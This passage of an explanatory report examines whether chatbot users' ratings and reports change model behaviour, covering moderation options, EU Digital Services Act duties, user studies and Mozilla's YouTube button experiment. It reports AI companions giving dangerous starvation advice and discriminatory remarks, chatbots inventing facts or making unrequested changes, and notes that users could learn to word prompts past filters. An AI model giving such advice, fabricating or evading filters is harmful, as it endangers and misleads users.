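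Chai, a smaller companion app, confirmed 540 reports in the same three categories. It lets people report characters and single messages. In *Urgent Help and Support Services*, Chai Research promises not to tell a character's creator who reported it, but the company could keep that promise and still tell the reporter the outcome.

### Which changes the reporter would notice

If a moderator agrees that Coach Mia's advice was dangerous, the company has several ways to act on it.

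| Action | What changes | What the reporter notices in the next message |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the character | One character and its instructions | The character is gone, if the app also closes existing chats |
| Adding a filter | Software that checks prompts or answers | A blocked or replaced message, if the filter recognizes it |
| Creating a test case | The prompts that engineers try on their models | Nothing |
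| Retraining the model | The shared model's weights | Nothing until the new version is in service |

Removing Coach Mia is the most visible remedy, but it does not change the shared model, so another character with similar instructions could still give the same advice.

A filter can also act on chats with that second character. When Character.AI's filter removes an answer, the user sees a pop-up about the rules. Chai's software sends inappropriate prompts to a different model, which Chai has trained to explain that they are not acceptable.

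Filters also block harmless messages, so a company has reason not to tighten one after a single report. Suppose one message in 1,000 is harmful, and a new filter catches 95% of harmful messages but wrongly blocks 1% of the others. Out of a million messages, it would block 950 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 91% of the blocked messages would be harmless.

A test case is a saved prompt that engineers can try on later versions. Nomi, another companion app, told eSafety that it kept details of prompts flagged by its software so that it could use them in future red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. A single test proves little because answers vary at random. If Coach Mia gives the dangerous advice 5% of the time, an unrepaired model will pass 95% of single tests. Engineers would need 59 harmless answers in a row before the chance of an unrepaired model producing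 them all fell below 5%. For the same reason, a sensible answer the next day is poor evidence to the user who filed the report that anyone has fixed the problem.

Retraining changes a model most deeply but takes the longest. Character.AI told eSafety that it had retrained filters and "re-aligned" models after red-teaming, and Chai had also retrained its filters. Nomi gave every companion a hidden instruction to reject child sexual abuse and the encouragement of self-harm. Such an instruction can affect the next message.

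These changes followed the companies' own tests, and eSafety doesn't connect any of them to a user's report. The French company Mistral AI makes the connection more directly in *How can I report harmful or illegal content?*, which says that reporting lets the company use the conversation to help stop its services from generating such illegal content again. But no public figures show how often a report to any of these companies leads to a test case, a new filter or a retrained model.

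A user who only wants to remove Coach Mia from her own app may not need a moderator. Chai lets users block specific characters and hide explicit messages in their settings. These changes are personal to the user and don't require anyone's review.

### The right to a reply in the EU

EU law gives some people who report content a right to an answer. Article 16 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires hosting services, which store information provided by users at their request, to let anyone report specific items as illegal. If the person reporting leaves contact details, the company must confirm receipt without undue delay, and later tell them what it decided and how to challenge the decision. This duty is firmer than OpenAI's promise to reply "as appropriate".

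The duty in Article 16 covers only illegal content, and much of what CCDH reported was harmful to a 13-year-old but not clearly illegal. The article also entitles the reporter to a decision about one item, but not to different answers from the chatbot.

Whether it applies to a chatbot's answers was still unsettled in late 2026. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that on August 31 ChatGPT became the first chatbot the European Commission designated a very large online search engine. The Commission called it a "hybrid service" because it responds to prompts and also searches the web. OpenAI has until the end of December to meet the additional duties, which include risk assessments and independent audits, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

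The designation doesn't determine whether Article 16 applies, because that article binds hosting services of any size and the Act never specifies whether a search engine is one. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that search engines are hosting services, but acknowledge that legal scholars disagree. They also conclude that a model's answers don't meet the definition of hosted information, since the model produces them rather than the user. Prompts arguably do meet it, and custom GPTs are the clearest case because people upload instructions for OpenAI to store and publish.

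Vermeulen and Lemoine add in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that the decision doesn't appear to distinguish between ChatGPT's functions, and that the Commission may or may not designate the chat function in its own right. MLex's *EU services integrating DeepSeek could be violating DSA's freedom-of-expression rules* (2025) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, told members of the European Parliament in 2025 that language models on their own fall outside the Act, but a service that builds one in may fall within it.

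OpenAI applies the Act more broadly than settled law requires. Its *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page offers users a form for reporting illegal content under Article 16, and its yearly report under the Act includes ChatGPT among the services covered. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) acknowledges that the Act covers "some aspects" of Claude.ai, but its overview doesn't list them. An EU user therefore has a strong claim to a reply when she reports an illegal custom GPT, but an uncertain claim when she reports an answer in a private chat.

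OpenAI publishes figures on these notices, including median response times, in spreadsheets. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that OpenAI closed some reports without action because reviewers found no violation. The measures the letter defines mostly concern whether people can see content or use the service, so retraining a model would not obviously count as one.

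A legal duty also doesn't guarantee a quick or satisfying answer. On social media, where Article 16 clearly applies, the monitoring group digiQ found that Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess ordinary users' notices of illegal content. TikTok took half an hour but left nearly 80% of the content online, according to INACH's *digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*.

### Why reporters hear so little

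The companies seldom explain their limited replies, but the volume of reports is a likely reason. ChatGPT's search function had about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2026. If one in 10,000 sent a report each month, reviewers would have about 600 a day to read from the EU alone. This could explain slow decisions, but software can send an acknowledgment with a case number at almost no cost.

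Privacy matters when a report involves another person, because telling the reporter that Coach Mia's creator has lost an account reveals something about the creator. A report about a private chat with ChatGPT involves no such person.

People can also abuse the reporting system. They may report a character because they dislike its creator, or learn from a detailed explanation how to word a prompt so that it passes the filter. OpenAI warns that it may act against people who send "manifestly unfounded" notices. It promises more to Australians who complain about its compliance with their country's Online Safety Act. According to OpenAI's *The Australian Online Safety Act*, it will acknowledge these complaints and aims to review them within ten business days.

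### Reporting a flaw in the model

A moderation queue is designed for reviewing single items, but Coach Mia's advice may come from a fault in the model that affects thousands of characters. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that reporting by outsiders is far less developed for such flaws in general-purpose AI than it is in software security, where researchers have established ways to report a weakness and follow its repair.

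Longpre and colleagues propose a standard form for flaw reports and rules of conduct for the researchers who send them, so that companies can reproduce and prioritize problems more easily. Companies would run disclosure programs modeled on bug bounties, which reward people for finding software faults, and would promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. The researchers also want a shared system for passing reports on, because a trick that defeats one company's model often works on others, while a report sent through ChatGPT's menu reaches only OpenAI.

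In a report of this kind, a researcher could show that the model behind Coach Mia recommends starvation to anyone who asks a "coach" for help, and include the prompts and the failure rate. Engineers could turn that into a test case the same day. The woman who pressed the button on her phone submitted one conversation, and a moderator would have to recognize it as a sign of a wider problem before anyone tested the model.

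## Do users think their feedback works, and does it?

Companies rarely tell users what they did with a rating or a report, so people judge whether their feedback worked by the chatbot's next few messages. Those messages are weak evidence because they vary by chance and with what the user types. A user may therefore think feedback worked when it had no effect, or miss a small improvement that it caused.

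### Machine, baby or cosplayer

In *User-Driven Value Alignment*, Fan, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied people who had tried to correct an AI companion after it said something discriminatory. They analyzed 77 complaints from seven social media platforms, including Reddit and China's Xiaohongshu, and interviewed 20 people who had posted such complaints. All 20 had used companion apps for at least five hours a week for more than six months. During the interviews, they chatted with a biased companion and tried to correct it while thinking aloud.

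All 20 described the companion as a baby that learns from the people around it and that bad users can corrupt. Seventeen also called it a machine that follows its training data and its developers' design. Eleven compared it to a cosplayer, someone who dresses up as a character and says what the role requires. On this view, a companion playing a "domineering CEO" naturally looks down on the poor.

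Most of the interviewees held more than one of these views, and each is partly right. The machine view applies to the shared model, because its faults come largely from training and no single user can repair them. The cosplayer view applies to the character description, which the software inserts into the context. One interviewee added to the description that the character was polite and respected women, and found that discriminatory remarks became less likely.

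The baby view works well within a conversation, where a companion's replies depend on what the user has typed, but it is less accurate about other people's influence. After a companion called her character a "low-value woman", one Reddit user concluded that the bots must be learning misogyny from users, in a post that drew 529 upvotes. That would require the company to have trained the shared model on users' chats, and the original training data is at least as likely a source.

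One interviewee's companion became kinder after many gentle conversations, and the interviewee estimated that these chats now shaped 80% of its personality. But when the interviewee talked to the same companion from a new account, it made discriminatory remarks again. This suggests that the improvement came from the old account's conversation history and that the shared model hadn't changed.

### What experienced users thought of ratings

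Nine of the 20 interviewees had given low ratings, such as one star or a dislike. Six had regenerated replies or rewritten them by hand, and six had deleted part of the conversation ("backtracking").

Several interviewees found that these technical fixes didn't last. One called the effect of backtracking temporary, and another said that users have to backtrack again next time unless they also explain the problem to the companion. This fits how the features work. Regeneration produces another reply from the same model. Backtracking removes an offensive line that the model might have imitated later, but doesn't change the model or the character description that produced it. Rewriting should last longer, because it leaves a good example in the context.

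Backtracking can also be upsetting, because it can erase the happy parts of a conversation along with the offensive ones. One woman compared it to making her boyfriend forget several months of their relationship because of one infuriating remark.

Some interviewees had more faith in ratings. One thought a single low rating might do little but several could make the companion less offensive. Another rated messages partly for other people's benefit, believing the companion is "communal" and learns from everyone. Both beliefs are compatible with training on pooled ratings, although a few ratings from one account would hardly affect the shared model. Fan and colleagues explain in general terms how reinforcement learning makes low-rated replies less likely, but they don't show whether or how soon any of these apps trained on ratings.

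The interviewees' experience can't show whether ratings worked. The paper's lists of who tried what show that all nine people who gave low ratings had also argued with a companion, by reasoning with it or expressing anger. Those messages could have changed the next reply within seconds.

Interviewees generally expected patient explanation to have the most lasting effect, though two of them argued for hours without success and ended up exhausted. Fan and colleagues measured only how well people thought their methods worked in the short term, and they call for controlled experiments. They also recruited people who had complained in public. Users whose first low rating seemed to solve the problem had less reason to post about it, so they were less likely to be recruited. Harassment complaints about Replika leave out satisfied users in the same way.

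### People who never tried, and people who gave up

Some users have no beliefs about how feedback works because they don't know they can give any. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people about how they correct chatbots. The study mostly concerns typed feedback, such as corrections and follow-up instructions, rather than ratings. Eleven of the 16 regularly used chatbots for complex work at technology companies and universities. The other five, including schoolteachers and retired people, used them for simpler things such as general questions and clothing recommendations.

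These five often abandoned a conversation that had gone wrong. Four of them didn't know they could give feedback, which is the method that works fastest. "I didn't know it was possible," one said. Some added that ChatGPT had never asked them for feedback.

The experienced users knew they could correct a chatbot but often stopped trying. The researchers describe four barriers, in which the chatbot's faults and the user's reactions make each other worse.

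| Barrier | The chatbot's part | The user's part |
|---|---|---|
| Common ground | Drifts away from the goal of the task | Starts a new chat, which loses the shared context |
| Verifiability | Invents facts or sources | Skips checking the answer |
| Communication | Apologizes or guesses instead of asking what the user meant | Struggles to put the problem into words |
| Informativeness | Leaves things out or makes changes nobody requested | Types little more than "try again" |

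Ten of the 16 participants mentioned the chatbot losing track of the context. Past disappointment also affected whether people gave feedback. One said that if a certain kind of task had taken seven prompts, "I probably won't even try anymore." Believing that feedback doesn't work can therefore keep people from giving even the kinds that are effective.

The researchers then built FeedbackGPT, a chatbot interface designed to lower these barriers. Users could highlight a passage and attach a comment, compare two versions side by side, or ask the chatbot to explain how it had interpreted their feedback. Users who couldn't say what was wrong could open a panel where the chatbot asked them questions. The interface used GPT-4o without changing its weights.

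Twenty people tested FeedbackGPT. Each completed two writing tasks, such as a fellowship application or a plan to improve a neighborhood, one with FeedbackGPT and one with ordinary ChatGPT. They spent at least 20 minutes on each task, and the order of the two systems was random.

With FeedbackGPT, the share of feedback messages that referred to the goal of the task rose from 32% to 58%, and the share that said specifically what to change rose from 66% to 91%. The average message grew from 242 characters to 585, though some of the increase may be quoted text, because the software added highlighted passages to the user's message. The share of clearly worded messages was 85%, compared with 78% for ChatGPT, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Participants nevertheless felt that FeedbackGPT helped them express their feedback.

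Better feedback didn't lead to noticeably better results. Participants rated their satisfaction with the finished text at 3.91 out of 5 with FeedbackGPT and 3.87 with ChatGPT, and their productivity at 3.65 and 3.63. A 20-person test could miss a modest improvement, and the researchers didn't have independent judges compare the texts. Nine participants felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them. The study is good evidence that an interface can get people to say more precisely what they want, but not that the chatbot then gave them better results.

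Sharma, Zhang and colleagues also criticize thumbs buttons for not showing users how a company uses their feedback. They expect people to give better feedback when they can see its benefit. But if a thumbs down only enters a pool of training data, an honest explanation might lead to worse feedback from users who hoped to change the answers they get.

### Mozilla's test of YouTube's buttons

Measuring what a button does requires knowing what would have happened without the click. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found a way to do this for YouTube, and *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) reports the results.

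YouTube's recommender system selects existing videos for each account based partly on that account's past activity. A feedback button on YouTube therefore has an advantage over a chatbot's thumbs down, because a click can change a personal record that the software already keeps.

Volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly assigned them to one of six groups. For five of the groups, it added a "Stop Recommending" button to every video. In four of these, the button sent YouTube one of its own signals: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or "Remove from watch history". In the control group, the button looked the same but sent nothing, which Mozilla compares to a placebo in a medical trial. The sixth group didn't see the button.

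The experiment ran from December 2021 to June 2022. It had 22,722 volunteers, 6,147 of whom rejected at least one video, according to Mozilla's methods chapter, *Quantitative study*. The researchers paired each rejected video with the videos YouTube recommended to the same person afterward. Twenty-four research assistants judged about 44,000 of these pairs and counted a recommendation as bad if it was too similar to the rejected video. The control group showed how often bad recommendations appeared when the new button sent YouTube no signal.

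According to Mozilla's summary, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations compared with a control group whose button did nothing. Removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%. Even with the most effective option, people would have seen 57 unwanted videos for every 100 seen by the control group.

YouTube objected to the premise of Mozilla's study. A spokeswoman, Elena Hernandez, told the New York Times, "Our controls do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints," as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *YouTube ‘dislike’ button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds*. She said such filtering could create echo chambers, and that Mozilla's report didn't account for how YouTube's systems work.

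The objection is partly fair, because Mozilla counted a similar video from another channel as a failure even when the user had only asked YouTube to stop recommending one channel. But *Meager and inadequate*, Mozilla's chapter on the experiment, also checks whether "Don't recommend channel" stops recommendations from the rejected channel itself. In the control group, about 0.4% of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video. The button reduced this to about 0.1%, so it mostly did what its label says, but not always. Some users who still got these recommendations may have gone back to the channel themselves, although Mozilla doubts that this explains every case.

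Tubefilter (2022) points out that the volunteers may not represent YouTube's users, and that Mozilla's Firefox competes with Google's Chrome. Because Mozilla assigned the groups at random, even an unrepresentative sample shouldn't favor one button over another, but the effects could be larger or smaller among other people.

### Where beliefs and measurements disagree

Mozilla also asked volunteers about their earlier experience with YouTube's own controls. Mozilla's *‘Nothing changed’* reports 2,757 responses, 596 of which didn't mention using those controls. Among the rest, 39.3% said their recommendations hadn't changed, 27.6% said they had, and 23.0% described mixed results. Almost a quarter of those with mixed results said unwanted videos went away at first and then gradually returned.

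Only about two in five people surveyed said the controls had changed nothing, and every button had at least a small effect in the experiment. Mozilla overstates both findings when it concludes in its summary that people feel the controls don't change their recommendations at all, and that "They're right." But someone who used "Dislike" could easily have missed its effect, since few people would notice 88 unwanted videos instead of 100. The survey also can't show whether any particular person was right, because people answered it when they installed the extension, before the experiment had measured anything.

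A test with simulated users produced a very different ranking of the buttons. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) set up automated accounts that each watched 40 videos on one topic, such as right-wing politics or criticism of religion. Each account then tried 40 times to get rid of the topic, using the same method each time. The researchers also surveyed 300 US adults and asked those who had used a button against unwanted videos to rate its effectiveness from 1 to 5.

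| Button | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Topic removed from homepage (simulated users) | Users' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% | 4.10 |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% | 3.76 |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% | 3.42 |
| Dislike | 12% | 30% to 45% | 2.52 |

Users ranked the buttons in almost the same order as Mozilla's experiment did. But they underrated "Not interested" compared with the simulation's results, and 44% of those surveyed hadn't known it existed.

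The way people use the buttons probably explains much of the disagreement. The simulated users repeatedly rejected one topic and watched nothing else in the meantime. Mozilla's volunteers who rejected any videos rejected about five each, and otherwise watched what they liked. Liu, Wu and Resnick point out that the volunteers may have watched videos similar to the ones they had rejected, or also pressed YouTube's own buttons. If people in the control group pressed YouTube's buttons, Mozilla's buttons would look less effective than they were. But the simulation had only about 20 accounts per method, and no method significantly reduced the topic's presence in the recommendations shown beside a video.

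The companion-app user who trusted repeated low ratings may therefore have been reasonable. Repeated, consistent feedback can have a large effect on a system that stores it with the user's account. On a chatbot that doesn't, repeated thumbs downs would affect that user's answers no more than a single one.

### How an inactive button can seem to work

Suppose that a chatbot's thumbs down does nothing and that 60% of its answers to household questions are too long. A user who clicks it after an overlong answer and asks a similar question in a new chat still has a 40% chance of getting a short answer. If a million users each did this five times, about 87,000 of them would get a short answer after at least four of their clicks, which would look to them like good evidence that the button works.

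People also tend to click when an answer is unusually bad, and the next answer is then likely to be better simply because of regression to the mean. If a chatbot's answers average 300 words and a user objects only to those over 500, the next answer will usually be shorter whether or not she clicks.

Similarly, Mozilla found that YouTube recommendations resembling a rejected video became rarer over the following weeks, while the effect of the buttons stayed about the same. Even people whose button sent nothing would therefore have seen fewer unwanted videos over time, perhaps because other videos had become popular or because YouTube gives less weight to old interests.

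A typed correction makes the click seem even more effective. If the woman types "two sentences please" after her click, she may credit the click for the short answer that follows, and for later ones too if the chatbot's memory stores the remark. Later answers may also be shorter because she has learned to ask for brief ones. She could also credit the click for a change caused by an update to the shared model soon afterward.

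A user can just as easily make the opposite mistake and conclude that a working button does nothing. Suppose the button reduces her chance of getting an overlong answer from 60% to 50%. There would still be a 50% chance that most of her next five answers would be too long, compared with 68% if the button did nothing. Five answers are too few to tell whether the button works, but a comparison of many users could show it.

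### A test for chatbots

Neither Fan and colleagues nor Sharma, Zhang and colleagues compared a working rating button with an inactive one. Researchers could do this by adapting Mozilla's design. They would ask volunteers which kind of answers they prefer, without telling the chatbot, then randomly give half a working thumbs-down button and half an identical one that sends nothing. Both buttons would show the same thank-you message. They would also need to be equally easy to reach, because convenience affects how often people click. Mozilla's volunteers sent about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos with the extra button and 37 without it, although the difference was statistically reliable only after Mozilla's researchers excluded the heaviest users.

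The volunteers would use the chatbot normally for about eight weeks. At the start and every two weeks after that, software would submit the same questions several times through each account, always in new chats to keep earlier conversations out of the context. Judges who didn't know which button a volunteer had would decide whether the answers matched that person's stated preference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 50% in the share of answers that are too long, the researchers would need about 390 answers from each group, or more if answers from the same account tend to be alike.

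The difference between the groups would measure personal adaptation. If the company released a new model in the fifth week, both groups would get it, so the update wouldn't look like an effect of the button. Because both groups use the same model, this test couldn't show whether ratings improve it. To find that out, the company would have to train versions with and without the ratings, as Meta did with heart reactions.

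Both groups will probably type about as many corrections at first, but people who stop believing their button works may start typing more. The researchers should therefore count the corrections and switch memory off for a random half of each group. If answers improved only for people with memory on, the typed corrections could be the reason.

A third group would help to interpret a negative result. When these volunteers pressed thumbs down, the chatbot would ask what was wrong and save their reply as a note. If the chatbot's answers to them didn't improve either, the test would probably not be sensitive enough to detect a real effect of the ordinary button.

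Every two weeks, the researchers would also ask all volunteers whether the chatbot's answers had changed and what they thought had caused any change. If the answers were the same in both main groups but a third of each group believed that rating had helped, chance, typed corrections and updates would be enough to explain the belief. If the answers improved only in the group with the working button but both groups' beliefs were the same, users would be failing to notice a real benefit.

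Volunteers would have to agree in advance that their button might be inactive. Mozilla explained publicly that some of its buttons would send nothing. Warning volunteers could make them more skeptical than ordinary users, so the experiment would compare beliefs between groups better than it would measure how common those beliefs are in everyday use. Report buttons should stay active, because an inactive one could leave a dangerous message unreviewed.

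Outside researchers could run a simpler version with automated accounts, as Liu, Wu and Resnick did on YouTube, if the chatbot's terms allow it. Half the accounts would give a thumbs down to every answer over 100 words, and the other half would ask the same questions without rating anything. None would type a correction. A few weeks later, all of them would ask a new set of questions in new chats. This would show whether ratings alone had shortened the answers, but not what people believe.
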